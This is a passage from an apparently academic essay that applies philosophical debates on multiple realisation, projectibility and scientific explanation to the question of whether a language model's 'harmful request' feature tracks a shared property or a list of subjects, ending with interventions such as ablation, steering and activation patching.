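Kim considered the objection that any category can be written as a disjunction. All emeralds are either African or non-African, for instance, yet we can still project from one emerald to the next. He replied that African and non-African emeralds are similar in the way that matters, whereas jadeite and nephrite are not. A disjunction causes trouble only when it joins unlike things, but he gave no independent test of when things are too unlike. Michael Strevens later tried to say more about this by requiring that an explanation be cohesive.

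Kim then applied the argument to pain, which we can set out in six steps:

1. A creature is in pain when, and only when, it is in a suitable physical state. Call the state N₁ in humans, N₂ in reptiles and N₃ in Martians.
2. Any regularities about pain hold because of regularities about these physical states.
3. Pain therefore always goes together with the disjunction "N₁ or N₂ or N₃". If being in pain is simply having some state with the right causes and effects, then pain is that disjunction.
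4. The physical states are so unlike that evidence about one does not support claims about the others, so the disjunction is not projectible.
5. Pain is then not projectible either.
6. Scientific laws need projectible categories, so there are no laws about pain in general. There may be laws about human pain, reptile pain and Martian pain.

For example, we might have good evidence that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious. Kim thought we should not expect the same of Martians, because the regularity depends on how human brains are wired, and Martian brains are wired differently.

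If pain and the disjunction always go together, someone convinced that pain is projectible could reverse step 5 and conclude that the disjunction is projectible too. Kim acknowledged this but found his own direction more compelling because, on the view he was attacking, the physical states make the psychological regularities true.

He also made the argument in terms of causal powers. Sciences classify things by their causal powers, he argued, and each instance of pain has exactly the powers of the physical state that realises it. If those states have different powers, instances of pain belong to different causal categories. He thought that denying this would mean accepting powers that appear at the higher level with no basis in the lower one.

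Kim still treated the word "pain" as meaningful, because he distinguished concepts, which belong with words and their meanings, from properties, which are part of the world's causal structure. English speakers share a concept of jade because they share criteria for calling something jade, such as colour and hardness, even though no single mineral corresponds to it. The same could be true of a feature's label. Researchers might agree on which requests count as harmful, and so share a concept, even if there is no single property that the network detects.

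### How unlike things can come to behave alike

Jerry Fodor replied to Kim in *Special sciences* (1997). According to Block, Fodor argues that jade is a poor analogy for pain because jade is a closed disjunction and pain is an open one. Only the substances that are actually jade could be jade in any possible world, whereas a silicon creature could be in pain even if no such creature exists.

Ned Block was unconvinced, arguing that an open disjunction seems even less projectible than a closed one because it includes realisers that nobody has thought of yet. The distinction does matter for features, because a unit that responds only to a fixed list of subjects cannot be active on a new kind of harm. But even if a unit can respond to new cases, the old cases may give us no evidence about them.

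Fodor also treated the existence of higher-level laws as a fact about the world. He wrote that only God decides whether there are laws about pains, and whether the pains they cover are multiply realised. Loewer (2019), in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, finds that Fodor wavers between this metaphysical claim and a weaker claim about what we can know. Fodor had asked why there is anything except physics, and he seems to have meant how other sciences can have their own laws if physics is complete. Loewer grants that the metaphysical claim answers this question in a sense, but calls it immensely implausible. It does not explain why creatures with quite different physical makeups should obey the same psychological law.

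In his reply to Kim, Block agreed with much of the argument, including its force against categories like dormitivity, the property of causing sleep. Secobarbital and diazepam both cause sleep, but they are chemically different and work in different ways. If every sleeping drug we had tested caused cancer, but all of them were secobarbital, we would have little reason to expect diazepam to cause cancer. Dormitive substances are alike in causing sleep, and calling them "dormitive" only restates that effect. Similarly, if a feature's cases had nothing in common except that the model refuses them, it would be true that the model refused a request because it was the kind of request it refuses, but we would have learned very little.

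However, Block argued that realisers are rarely as unlike as Kim supposed. One reason is that the laws of nature limit the ways of building something that does a complicated job. He calls this the Disney Principle, after the films in which teacups talk, because a real thinking thing needs more structure than a teacup. Another is that processes such as natural selection, learning and deliberate design tend to produce the same result from different materials. Pens differ in mechanism and material, but they tend not to dissolve in ink. Children come to understand fractions by different routes and end up with much the same understanding.

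Block's best example is from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who studied how animals and people extend a response from one stimulus to another. When stimuli are placed at suitable distances in an abstract psychological space, the probability of extending the response falls off roughly exponentially with the distance d:

p(d) ≈ e^(−kd)

The constant k sets how quickly it falls. Shepard found curves of this shape in how pigeons perceive colour and how people perceive Morse code. He also showed that, under some simple assumptions about a creature's needs, a good engineer would build such a curve into it. We can therefore expect the same curve in other evolved creatures, whatever their brains are like.

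Other regularities do not carry over. Some people who have lost a hand feel touches on the missing hand when someone touches their cheek, because the brain areas that receive signals from the hand and the cheek happen to be next to each other, and signals spread from one to the other. We have much less reason to expect this in a creature whose brain is arranged differently.

Block concluded that a category can be projectible with respect to some properties and not others, and to a greater or lesser degree. Even "grue" is arguably projectible when paired with a suitable category. Suppose an "emerire" is an emerald if discovered before the year 2000 and a sapphire otherwise, and t in the definition of "grue" is the same date. Then all emerires are grue, assuming that emeralds are green and sapphires are blue, and past examples seem to support this claim as well as they support claims about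 either gem. Block takes the example from Donald Davidson, who argued that we should ask whether whole hypotheses are projectible, because a single word is not projectible by itself.

On this view, green jadeite also gives at least slight support to the claim that nephrite is green, because anything that looks and behaves like jade has to meet some physical constraints. A and B in the calculation above are therefore not quite independent. If the probability of B given A is 0.6, becoming certain of A raises the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.6.

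Training a network is a kind of learning, so Block's reply bears directly on features. A developer who trains a model to refuse requests about weapons, fraud and poisoning gives the detectors for these subjects a common effect, even if they share little else. We would then have some reason to project refusal from one trained subject to another, but less reason to project the peculiarities of a particular detector, such as how it responds to a word with spaces between its letters. Refusal would extend to a subject that training did not cover only if that subject resembled the others in some way the network had learned to use.

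Block added two cautions. First, it is easy to invent a story about why selection would favour a trait. For example, we might say that pain distracts us because it is useful to attend to an injury, but someone with a sprained ankle who is running from a bear would do better not to be distracted. A story about why training would have produced a general harm detector needs the same checking. Second, design explains why pens share several properties, and so why we can project from one pen to another, but it doesn't follow that being a pen causes anything. Likewise, a projectible feature may be a reliable sign of refusal without producing it.

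### Clusters without a shared ingredient

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that some categories are held together only by overlapping similarities. Board games, ball games and children's singing games, for example, resemble one another in various ways, as members of a family do, but he found nothing common to all of them. He compared such a concept to a thread, which can be strong even though no single fibre runs its whole length.

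Wittgenstein also considered someone who insists that games do share a property, namely the disjunction of all these resemblances. He replied that this was only playing with words. But the objection has some force against his own view when we turn from language to explanation. The cluster of harmful requests described earlier, where a request needs two of three ingredients, is itself a disjunction:

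(material and victim) or (material and safeguard) or (victim and safeguard).

If nothing connects the three ingredients, knowing that a request involves a dangerous material and a way around a safeguard doesn't help us predict whether it also involves a victim. Overlap alone makes it easier to recognise new members of the category, but gives us no reason to expect them to share any further properties.

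In work from the 1980s and 1990s, the philosopher Richard Boyd argued that many scientific categories are homeostatic property clusters, which are groups of properties that tend to occur together because of some underlying mechanism. Finding a few of the properties is therefore evidence for the rest. A biological species is the usual example. Its members share many traits because of common descent, interbreeding and similar surroundings, although an individual may lack any particular trait and still belong. Boyd thought moral goodness might also be such a cluster, because goods such as friendship and cooperation tend to support one another.

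To treat "harmful request" as a cluster in Boyd's sense, we would have to say what makes its ingredients occur together. One candidate is the asker's aim. Someone who wants to injure another person usually needs a means, a target and a way past whatever protects the target, so the three would occur together more often than chance would predict. This mechanism would operate in the world that produced the training text. A network could learn the resulting correlations without representing the aim, and would then do well on ordinary harmful requests but might fail on requests with only some of the usual ingredients. The bleach and ammonia request was an example, since it involved a dangerous mixture but nobody who meant any harm.

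### Whether harmful things share a descriptive pattern

The examples so far have been categories we could hope to describe in neutral terms. "Harmful" also evaluates, since calling a request harmful normally means counting something against it. Some philosophers think the things an evaluative word applies to may share nothing that we could state without using evaluative words.

John McDowell gave an influential version of this claim in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). He accepted that two actions cannot differ in value without differing in some other way. But he argued that we might list every action that a community calls cruel, describe each in neutral terms, and still find no way to group just those actions together. Someone who did not understand why the community cares about cruelty could not tell from the list how to continue it. Teasing a friend, staying silent and telling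 the truth can each be cruel on one occasion and kind on another, and the difference may be hard to state without mentioning cruelty.

Philosophers now call this the shapelessness thesis. It resembles Fodor's point about money. Cruel acts have their cruelty in common, but on this view that shared feature does not appear in the lower-level description. The thesis therefore differs from the claim that "cruel" is only a label for a list.

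Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, discusses thick concepts, such as cruelty and courage, which seem to describe and evaluate at once. She argues that anyone who thinks we cannot split these concepts into a neutral description and a separate evaluation must accept shapelessness, and with it particularism. In its strongest form, particularism is the view that there are no true general moral principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* suggests that the most defensible version is a more cautious one, on which there may be some moral principles but good moral judgement does not depend on having a suitable supply of them.

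Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin with the way new descriptive facts change our moral judgements. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge the action wrong. We then learn that breaking it saved a life and judge the action right. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and we judge it wrong again.

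Their main argument is about how people learn words like "right". People learn them from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new cases and mostly agree. Since value depends on description, the right actions correspond to some collection of descriptions, possibly an infinite one. If those descriptions had no pattern, a learner's examples would give no guidance about the next case, and it would be a mystery how anyone learned the word. So there must be a pattern that learners pick up, even if nobody can state it.

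A particularist can answer that the pattern learners pick up is an evaluative one. After seeing several cruel acts, a child grasps what is bad about them and recognises the same badness elsewhere. The difficulty remains, because the child still has to recognise the badness from what can be seen and heard. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu nevertheless finds no compelling argument against shapelessness from Jackson, Pettit and Smith, and concludes that particularism remains viable.

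Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a pattern. If a pattern can be any rule that maps descriptions to the right verdicts, however complicated, then the argument from learning is strong, but the pattern it establishes might be too complicated for anyone to understand. If a pattern has to be a simple similarity that people could notice and describe, then success in learning does not show that there is one.

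A language model's only input is text, so if it applies "harmful" to new requests, it must do so by some function of the text. So there is certainly a pattern in the first sense. But a list of subjects is also a function of the text, and so is a cluster of overlapping similarities. The argument from learning counts against the list only to the extent that the model correctly identifies kinds of harm unlike those it was trained on.

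Shapelessness also need not have anything to do with value. Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that more general factors explain both the thesis and the observations that seem to support it. An ordinary word like "tall" shows how this might be so. A tall child, a tall building and a tall glass have no height in common, and which heights count as tall depends on what we are comparing. If "harmful" works partly this way, researchers who look through the texts that activate a "harmful request" latent may find no neutral description that covers them all. They could not conclude from this that the latent is a list, since the same would be true of a latent that tracked harmfulness perfectly.

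### Multiple realisation in deep networks

Philosophers have recently returned to multiple realisation because neural networks seem to offer real examples of it. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, discuss networks that may share abilities with humans, such as recognising speech or processing grammar. People often conclude from multiple realisation that psychological categories are not identical to physical ones, and that researchers can study the mind without looking at the brain or any other system that realises it. McGrath and Russin accept the first conclusion, partly because of Fodor's claim that a wildly disjunctive physical category cannot be a psychological kind, but they argue that the second does not follow.

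They use chess to explain why. A pawn can be a piece of wood, a coconut on the sand or an image on a screen, so no physical property makes something a pawn. Someone who already knows the rules can ignore what the pieces look like. But someone trying to work out the rules by watching would learn a lot from noticing that the eight pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, since this suggests that they all move in the same way. Interpretability researchers are like the person watching, because nobody gives them the rules a trained network follows.

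McGrath and Russin discuss one ability in different systems, such as a brain and a network, whereas the question about features concerns one property in different states of the same network. There is evidence that a network can carry harmfulness in many different patterns of activation. Kim allowed for such cases, noting that the physical basis of pain might change over time even within one animal. He would expect each pattern to need its own explanation. Fodor would ask whether the patterns share a role that supports generalisations, as different forms of money do.

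While this is unsettled, we can treat similarity between activations like similarity between chess pieces. If the directions for two kinds of harm are nearly parallel, we have reason to suspect that they have the same role, as we would for two pieces of the same shape. Directions that are far apart may still have the same role, just as two coconuts of different sizes can both be pawns.

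## What makes one generalisation more explanatory than another?

Kim's worry about jade was that tests on some members of a mixed category may teach us nothing about the others. Suppose, though, that researchers had tested a "harmful request" feature on every possible request and found a list of subjects that perfectly predicts its activity. Kim's worry would no longer apply, but many people would still feel that the list explains less than a single shared property would. Whether they are right depends on what makes one true generalisation more explanatory than another. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) points out that no theory of scientific explanation has won general agreement. Philosophers have still proposed several standards for comparing explanations, and these differ considerably in how they rate lists.

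### Unification

In papers from 1981 and 1989, Philip Kitcher argued that science explains by using a few patterns of argument to derive many conclusions. A pattern is an argument with blanks, together with instructions for filling them. For example, to explain the path of a planet or a cannonball, a physicist writes down the forces on the body, sets their sum equal to its mass times its acceleration, and solves for the path. The steps are the same in both cases, and only the entries in the blanks differ. Kitcher counts a derivation as an explanation if it belongs to the set of derivations that best unifies what we believe, which is the set that gets the most conclusions from the fewest and strictest patterns.

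If a feature tracks a shared property, one pattern covers every refusal it produces: the request asks for help in doing harm, the feature is active on such requests, and its activity makes the model refuse. If the feature only combines three subject detectors, we need separate patterns for weapons, fraud and poisoning.

But we could merge these three patterns by beginning the argument with "the request is about weapons or fraud or poisoning". This is a mild case of spurious unification. An extreme case is explaining every event by saying that God willed it and that whatever God wills happens, which gives a single pattern from which any conclusion follows. Kitcher argued that unification is spurious if we could change the instructions for filling the blanks and then derive any sentence at all. This test excludes the appeal to God's will, but it may not exclude the merged list, since we cannot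 use the list to derive a refusal to share a soup recipe. We would also need a way of counting patterns that does not depend on our vocabulary, and Goodman's "grue" shows how hard that is to find.

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, raise a different difficulty for Kitcher. Jones, a man, takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Kitcher would say that the pills don't explain this, because always citing the sex of men who fail to become pregnant gives a more unified set of explanations. His reasoning assumes that a less unified explanation is no explanation. In that case, Galileo's law of falling bodies explained nothing once Newton had found more general laws. If less unified explanations are only shallower, then the pills do explain why Jones didn't become pregnant, though not very well. Hitchcock and Woodward conclude that Kitcher's account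 cannot include both a threshold below which nothing is explained and degrees of depth above it.

### Invariance and depth

Hitchcock and Woodward propose that a generalisation explains an outcome by showing what the outcome depends on. An explanation states the actual value of some variable, X = x, and a relation Y = g(X), from which the outcome Y = y follows. The relation must still hold under at least some interventions on X that would change Y. It need not be a law, and it may have exceptions. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward calls such a relation invariant and notes that invariance, unlike lawhood, comes in degrees.

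One of their examples relates a plant's height Y to the water X₁ and fertiliser X₂ it receives:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

U stands for unknown sources of error. If a₁ is 2 centimetres per litre, three more litres would have made the plant 6 centimetres taller. The equation is explanatory because it answers what Hitchcock and Woodward call a what-if-things-had-been-different question. But it is shallow, because it would fail if the amounts changed by much. A theory of how plants grow would hold under more interventions and so answer more of these questions.

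They think the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation is to turn a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law says that a body dropped near the Earth's surface falls h = 4.9t² metres in t seconds. It is silent about what would happen if the Earth were heavier. From Newton's laws we get, for short drops without air resistance,

h ≈ ½(GM/R²)t²

where G is the gravitational constant and M and R are the mass and radius of the planet. With the values for Mars, the body falls about 1.9 metres in the first second. We now know something that Galileo's law itself depends on.

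Covering more kinds of thing does not by itself make a generalisation more explanatory. If we join Galileo's law of falling bodies to a law about gases with "and", the result also applies to gases, but it tells us nothing new about why a stone took three seconds to fall. Similarly, adding "the model refuses requests about fraud" to "the model refuses requests about weapons" covers more requests but does not help explain why the model refused one about weapons.

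Hitchcock and Woodward also consider a relation that is correct only in scattered places. They alter Galileo's law to

h + (h − h₀)(h − h₁)…(h − hₙ) = at²

The long product is zero at each of the heights h₀, h₁ and so on, so the altered law agrees with the original there. Suppose there are only two such heights, 5 and 20 metres, and that a is 5. The altered law correctly gives a fall of one second from 5 metres and two seconds from 20. But from 10 metres it gives 10 + (5 × −10) = −40 = 5t², which no time satisfies. The true answer is about 1.4 seconds. For a stone that fell from 5 metres, the altered law can correctly tell us how long the fall would have taken from 20. But Hitchcock and Woodward deny that it explains anything and compare it to a broken watch that is right twice a day. They suggest that, to be explanatory, a relation must hold throughout some range around the actual values.

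This requirement counts against some lists of cases. Suppose a model refuses to help forge a cheque, and someone explains the refusal by saying that the feature is active on anything about fraud. If the request is changed slightly, to ask for help spotting a forged cheque, and the feature is inactive, then the explanation fails close to the original case. However, requests have no obvious measure of distance like the height of a fall, so we would first have to decide which changes are small. A complete list of the right acts would also meet the requirement, since it would give the correct answer in every case.

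A category that gives correct answers for now may still be flawed. For example, the total amount of water a plant receives is a poor variable in one respect, because the same total has different effects depending on whether it arrives evenly over the season or all on the last day. Hitchcock and Woodward would replace it with the amount received each week. Similarly, "harmful request" might cover several kinds of request that affect the model differently, in which case they should be separated.

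On this account, it is hard to justify leaving out detail. Franklin-Hall (2014) points out in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that an explanation that describes the parts inside every black box can answer every question a coarser one can, as well as questions about what would happen if those parts changed. If the best explanation is the one that answers the most what-if questions, we should always prefer the finest detail. In a network, that would mean preferring individual weights and neurons to features, even if the features track perfectly good properties.

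### Abstraction with cohesion

Michael Strevens proposed nearly the opposite in *Depth* (2008), arguing that a good explanation leaves out everything that made no difference. He called this the kairetic account, and it is one of three kinds of account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* concentrates on. Strevens starts with a true, detailed description of an event's causes that implies the event happens. He then removes each detail or makes it less specific, as long as the description still implies the event. Whatever is left made a difference to the event. For example, if a ball weighing ten kilograms breaks a window, we can drop the ball's colour and replace its exact mass and speed with the statement that it was heavy and fast enough.

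Adding an alternative with "or" also removes detail, which creates a problem here. "A heavy ball hit the window or an explosion shook it to pieces" is less specific than "a heavy ball hit the window", and the breaking still follows from it. If we allowed this step, the description would no longer require a ball, so the ball would no longer count as having made a difference.

Strevens therefore added the requirement of cohesion. The different ways the description could be true must form a connected set of causally similar processes, so that small steps within the set lead from any one to any other. A ball of two kilograms and a ball of ten kilograms meet this condition because balls of every mass in between break windows in much the same way, whereas no such series of steps leads from the ball to the explosion.

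Of the main criteria, cohesion most directly excludes a disjunctive feature. If a network detects weapons, fraud and poisoning by unrelated processes, an explanation that begins "because the request was about weapons or fraud or poisoning" is not cohesive. But whether an explanation is cohesive depends on where it begins. In the wiring that Lindsey and colleagues described, features for particular harms feed into more general ones, which lead to refusal. Every refusal might involve the same process from the general features onwards, even if the routes to them differ greatly. "The model refused because its harmful-request features were active" could then be a cohesive explanation, even if the content of those features was still a list of separate harms.

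For the same reason, cohesion can also exclude too much. "Because the picture showed a dog" seems a reasonable explanation of a classifier's output even if the classifier recognises left-facing and right-facing dogs by separate routes. Strevens compared processes at the level of fundamental physics, where Fodor's different forms of money have very little in common. We could instead compare cases by a higher-level role, but then we would need to say which roles count. Kim's critics faced the same problem when they asked which similarities make a category fit for science.

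Researchers can at least measure how similar a network's activations are. By that measure, the kinds of harm that Zhao and colleagues compared were less cohesive at the end of the instruction than just before the reply. Similarity of activations is only a rough substitute for what Strevens had in mind, because different processes can produce similar activations.

### Proportionality and the variables problem

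Stephen Yablo introduced the idea of proportionality in 1992 with an example about a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. The pigeon sees a scarlet target and pecks. "It pecked because the target was red" seems a better explanation than "it pecked because the target was scarlet", since any other shade of red would also have made it peck. "Because the target was coloured" would be too broad, since the pigeon ignores blue. A proportional cause is just specific enough for its effect.

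James Woodward adapted this idea to explanations that answer what-if questions. In his version, an explanation should give accurate information about the conditions under which the effect would have been different, without distinguishing between states of the cause that make no difference to the effect. By this standard, the feature label "bomb request" would be too specific for a unit that is equally active on fraud, and "sensitive topic" would be too broad for a unit that is inactive on questions about illness.

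Franklin-Hall argues that this does not work unless we limit the variables we may use. Woodward allows anything that can take at least two values to be a variable, so she compares three explanations of the same peck:

| What the pigeon gets when it pecks | What it gets when it doesn't |
|---|---|
| a scarlet target | a cyan target |
| a red target | a target of some other colour |
| a red target, or food, or a tickle on the chin, or electrical stimulation of the brain | none of these |

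In the first row, each value of the cause goes with one value of the effect, and both what-if claims are true. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and does not peck at cyan. Taken literally, Woodward's definition therefore gives no reason to prefer "red" to "scarlet".

One could repair the definition by requiring the explanation to cover all the conditions under which the pigeon would or would not peck. Franklin-Hall calls this exhaustivity and suspects that Woodward had it in mind. It favours "red" over "scarlet", but it also favours the third row over the second if tickling or feeding the pigeon would make it peck. Ecologists explain a shortage of rabbits by an increase in foxes, but exhaustivity would require them to say instead that there was an increase in foxes, or a flood, or an outbreak of rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens, or anything else that could have reduced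 the population.

She then considers whether stability can help. A causal relation is more stable if it depends on fewer background conditions. For a red target to cause pecking, there must be enough light, and for food to cause it there may have to be enough moving air to carry the smell. The long disjunction needs all these conditions at once, so "red" is more stable. Unfortunately, we can write the conditions into the variable itself:

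(red target and enough light) or (food and enough moving air) or …

When we have done this for every cause, no background conditions remain. The new variable satisfies proportionality, exhaustivity and stability as fully as possible, but it is even less like anything a scientist would use.

Franklin-Hall concludes that we need some further limit on variables. We might require them to represent natural properties, but she is wary of this because in practice we would find out which properties are natural by seeing which ones scientists use. Another option, from John Campbell, is to prefer variables that people can already manipulate. Franklin-Hall's *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation* sketches an approach on which the best explanations are both abstract and built from factors that make the event stable.

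Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that Woodward's account already gives the right result if we remember that it takes the purpose of explanation to be identifying interventions that would have changed the event. If we learn that the pigeon pecked because the target was red, we know that another colour would have prevented the pecking. If we learn only that either the target was red, or the pigeon got food, or someone tickled it, we don't know which of these to change. An explanation should be specific enough to identify the factor that could have been different and abstract enough to describe how the event depended on it. For Blanchard, exhaustivity concerns how the pecking depends on the target's colour, and "red" describes this better than "scarlet rather than cyan".

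The reply explains well why a list is a poor explanation of a particular refusal. A user who learns that the model refused because the request was about weapons or fraud or poisoning cannot tell what to change. However, the reply assumes that we can tell one factor from several. That is easy for colours and tickling, but whether different kinds of harm are one factor or several is what we want to find out about the feature.

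Blanchard also limits his claim to explanations of single events. If someone asks why pigeons peck in general, he thinks listing all the ways pecking comes about is a perfectly good answer. Interpretability researchers often ask general questions, such as why a model refuses the requests it does, and Blanchard's argument is no objection to answering them with a complete list. But the list would not show that the model refuses requests about weapons and fraud for the same reason.

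A further dispute suggests that a list weakens an explanation most when we don't keep its entries separate. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober imagined a variable Y that equals 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If an explanation must not distinguish states that make no difference to the outcome, "Y was 6 because X was 3" is worse than "Y was 6 because X was 3 or 22", which seems wrong. According to Blanchard, Woodward has accepted this point and dropped the requirement. Without it, a table of the pigeon's response to every shade is no worse an explanation than "red". Likewise, a researcher who records how a feature responds to each subject separately has a respectable explanation, though a long one. Someone who reports only that the request was on the list leaves out which entry mattered.

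### The criteria applied to networks

Stefan Buijsman's *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (2022) applies Hitchcock and Woodward's account to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable. Buijsman holds that an explanation is a generalisation that shows what would happen in other possible cases, and that one explanation is deeper than another if it uses more abstract variables, applies more broadly or is more accurate. For example, if a system rejects a loan application, "because the applicant's income is below £25,000" shows what would happen at more income levels than "because the applicant's income is £21,340 rather than £40,000".

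A feature offers a similar gain over a list of neuron activations, because it replaces thousands of numbers with a single, more abstract variable. But abstraction and accuracy can conflict. For the feature that was strongly active on a question about *The Anarchist Cookbook*, "harmful request" is a more abstract but less accurate description than a list of the prompts that activate it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose a broader set of standards for interpretability, the Explanatory Virtues Framework. They were prompted partly by a case in which two groups studied the same model on the same task and gave contradictory explanations that both looked valid. They require a valid explanation to concern the network itself, refer to real things inside it, describe a continuous causal chain, and make predictions that could turn out false. To choose between valid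 explanations, they list virtues that they take to be signs that an explanation is true.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's clearest example of the difference between a valid explanation and a good one is a full computational trace, which records everything a network computes in getting from an input x to an output y. The trace is valid because it amounts to a proof that the network outputs y when given x, and it is as accurate and precise as an explanation can be. They still think it is a poor explanation, because it is as complicated as the network, treats every input separately, and does not lead to new predictions. Explaining a thousand refusals this way would take a thousand traces, which is no shorter than listing every case.

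The trace is a problem for measuring explanatory depth only by the number of what-if questions answered. With the weights, we can work out what the network would do on any other input, or after any change to its parts, by running it. Few explanations could answer more questions, yet we would understand very little. A feature leaves out some of this detail to give a shorter description that covers many inputs. That description is valuable only if the cases it groups belong together.

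Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to measure this with a quantity they call co-explanation. For an explanation E and observations x₁ and x₂, it is

log [ P(x₁ and x₂ | E) / ( P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) ) ]

Co-explanation is positive when an explanation makes the observations more likely to occur together than they would be if they were independent. Suppose x₁ is a refusal of a weapons request and x₂ a refusal of a fraud request. One explanation is that a single detector handles both requests and works with probability 0.5. Each refusal then has probability 0.5, and so does the pair, whereas independent refusals would both occur with probability 0.25. The co-explanation is therefore log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1. The other explanation is that two unrelated detectors each work with probability 0.5. Both refusals then occur with probability 0.25, and the co-explanation is log₂(0.25/0.25) = 0.

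The formula thus favours the common detector but, oddly, scores a perfect rule based on a shared property no higher than a perfect list. If an explanation implies that the model will certainly refuse both requests, all the probabilities are 1 and the co-explanation is log(1/1) = 0.

Measures of simplicity differ in how they treat lists. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders usually count a description as simple if few latents are active. A latent that combines weapons, fraud and poisoning then counts as one item, just as a latent for a single property would. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer to measure how much information it takes to state the explanation, so a long list counts as more complex. But they measure this length against a background theory, and the list would take very little information to state if that theory already had a short word for it. We would need a reason to prefer one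 background theory to another, just as we needed a reason to prefer "green" to "grue".

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take another virtue, being hard to vary, from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve its fit to the data after we subtract a penalty for complexity. A list of the requests a feature responds to passes this test if it fits all the data so far, because removing an entry would make the fit worse and adding one would only make the list longer. Its weakness appears when new data arrive. If the feature responds to an unexpected request about stalking, the list no longer fits, but we can just add "or stalking", which is why lists seem easy to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call success with new data fruitfulness and count it among the three most important virtues, along with simplicity and being hard to vary.

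Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate existing methods by how much weight each gives to each explanatory virtue. They give both sparse autoencoders and the usual ways of finding circuits the lowest grade on unification, because these methods don't favour a unified account over "a disjunction of accounts". Sparse autoencoders do somewhat better on co-explanation, because one dictionary has to describe all the activations from a layer. But researchers can enlarge the dictionary without much justification, and some latents have little effect on the model's output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi wonder whether cataloguing a model's features is much different from naming all the beetles in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact.

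They find compact proofs the most promising method. It turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about a model's performance. The simplest proof runs the model on every possible input, which gives an exact result but requires an enormous amount of computation. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof that is nearly as exact. This would give a practical meaning to the difference between a shared property and a list, because a shared property would let us prove something about all the cases at once instead of arguing separately for each entry. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

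| Criterion | What it requires of a feature | How a list of subjects does |
|---|---|---|
| Unification | One pattern of argument accounts for the feature's role in many cases. | Badly, unless merging the patterns with "or" counts as unifying them. |
| Invariance and depth | The label gives correct answers about what would happen if the input or the feature were different, including after small changes. | Badly if small changes to a request expose errors, but a complete and correct list passes. |
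| Cohesion | The cases lead to the behaviour through causally similar processes. | Badly if the subjects have separate routes, though the explanation may be cohesive from the point where the routes join. |
| Proportionality | The label is neither narrower nor broader than whatever changes the behaviour. | Badly as an explanation of one refusal, but possibly well as an answer to a general question. |
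| Explanatory virtues | The feature shortens the account of the network, succeeds with new data and leaves little room for convenient adjustments. | Badly if the list is long or needs new entries whenever new kinds of request appear. |

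## What do interventions on a feature establish?

On Hitchcock and Woodward's account, a relation explains an outcome only if it still holds when we intervene on the explaining factor. Such interventions are easy in a neural network because researchers can set any activation to a chosen value and run the rest of the model from there. The results show what depends on a feature, but much less about what the feature itself depends on. They therefore do little to distinguish a feature that responds to a shared property from one that responds to a list of cases.

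### Four ways to change an activation

Ablation removes a feature from the computation. Researchers run the model on a prompt up to the layer that contains the feature, set the feature's activation to zero, and run the later layers. If the model refused the prompt before and now answers it, it would not have refused without this feature's activity. Zero can be an unusual value for the later layers to receive, so researchers often substitute the feature's average over many prompts. This shows what the model would have done if the feature had carried no information specific to this prompt.

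Steering changes the activation h(x) to h(x) + αφ, where α is the chosen strength of the direction φ. If this makes a model refuse to share a soup recipe, we know that the model would have refused had the direction been that much stronger. But a large α can produce activations that never occur otherwise, so the result does not establish that any real prompt makes the direction that strong.

Activation patching avoids some of this artificiality by using a value from another prompt. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give an example from grammar. The researchers run a model on "The teacher" and record how strongly it prefers "are" to "is" as the next word. They run it on "The teachers" and save the activation a′ of one component. Then they run "The teacher" again, with a′ in place of the component's usual activation a. The change in the model's preference m is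 the component's indirect effect:

IE = m(x, with a set to a′) − m(x), where m(x) = log P("are") − log P("is")

For example, if m(x) is −3 before the swap and 1 after it, the indirect effect is 4. The model would have given "are" the higher probability if this component had been in the state that a plural subject produces.

Repeating this for thousands of features would be slow. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate the effects from the gradient, which is the rate at which m changes with a:

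IE ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a′ − a)

This estimate was accurate for most features but too low in some of the earliest layers, where averaging the gradient over ten points between a and a′ worked better.

An interchange intervention makes the same kind of swap to test a hypothesis about what a component represents. Researchers write down a simple algorithm the network might be following and choose the component they think carries one of the algorithm's variables. They swap the component's activation in the network, swap the variable's value in the algorithm, and compare the two outputs. If the outputs agree over many pairs of prompts, the researchers can claim that changing the component has the same effect as changing the variable.

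### The causal ladder

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung covers associations, such as whether certain activations predict refusal. The middle rung covers the effects of interventions, such as whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. The top rung covers counterfactuals about a particular case, such as whether some change in activations would have made the model refuse a harmful request that it answered. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one.

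Researchers can run a network again on exactly the same prompt with one activation changed. This answers the counterfactual question of what the model would have done with that edit. But people who call a feature "harmful request" usually want to know what the model would have done if the request had not been harmful. To answer that, we have to decide what else about the request stays the same, and editing the activations can't settle that choice.

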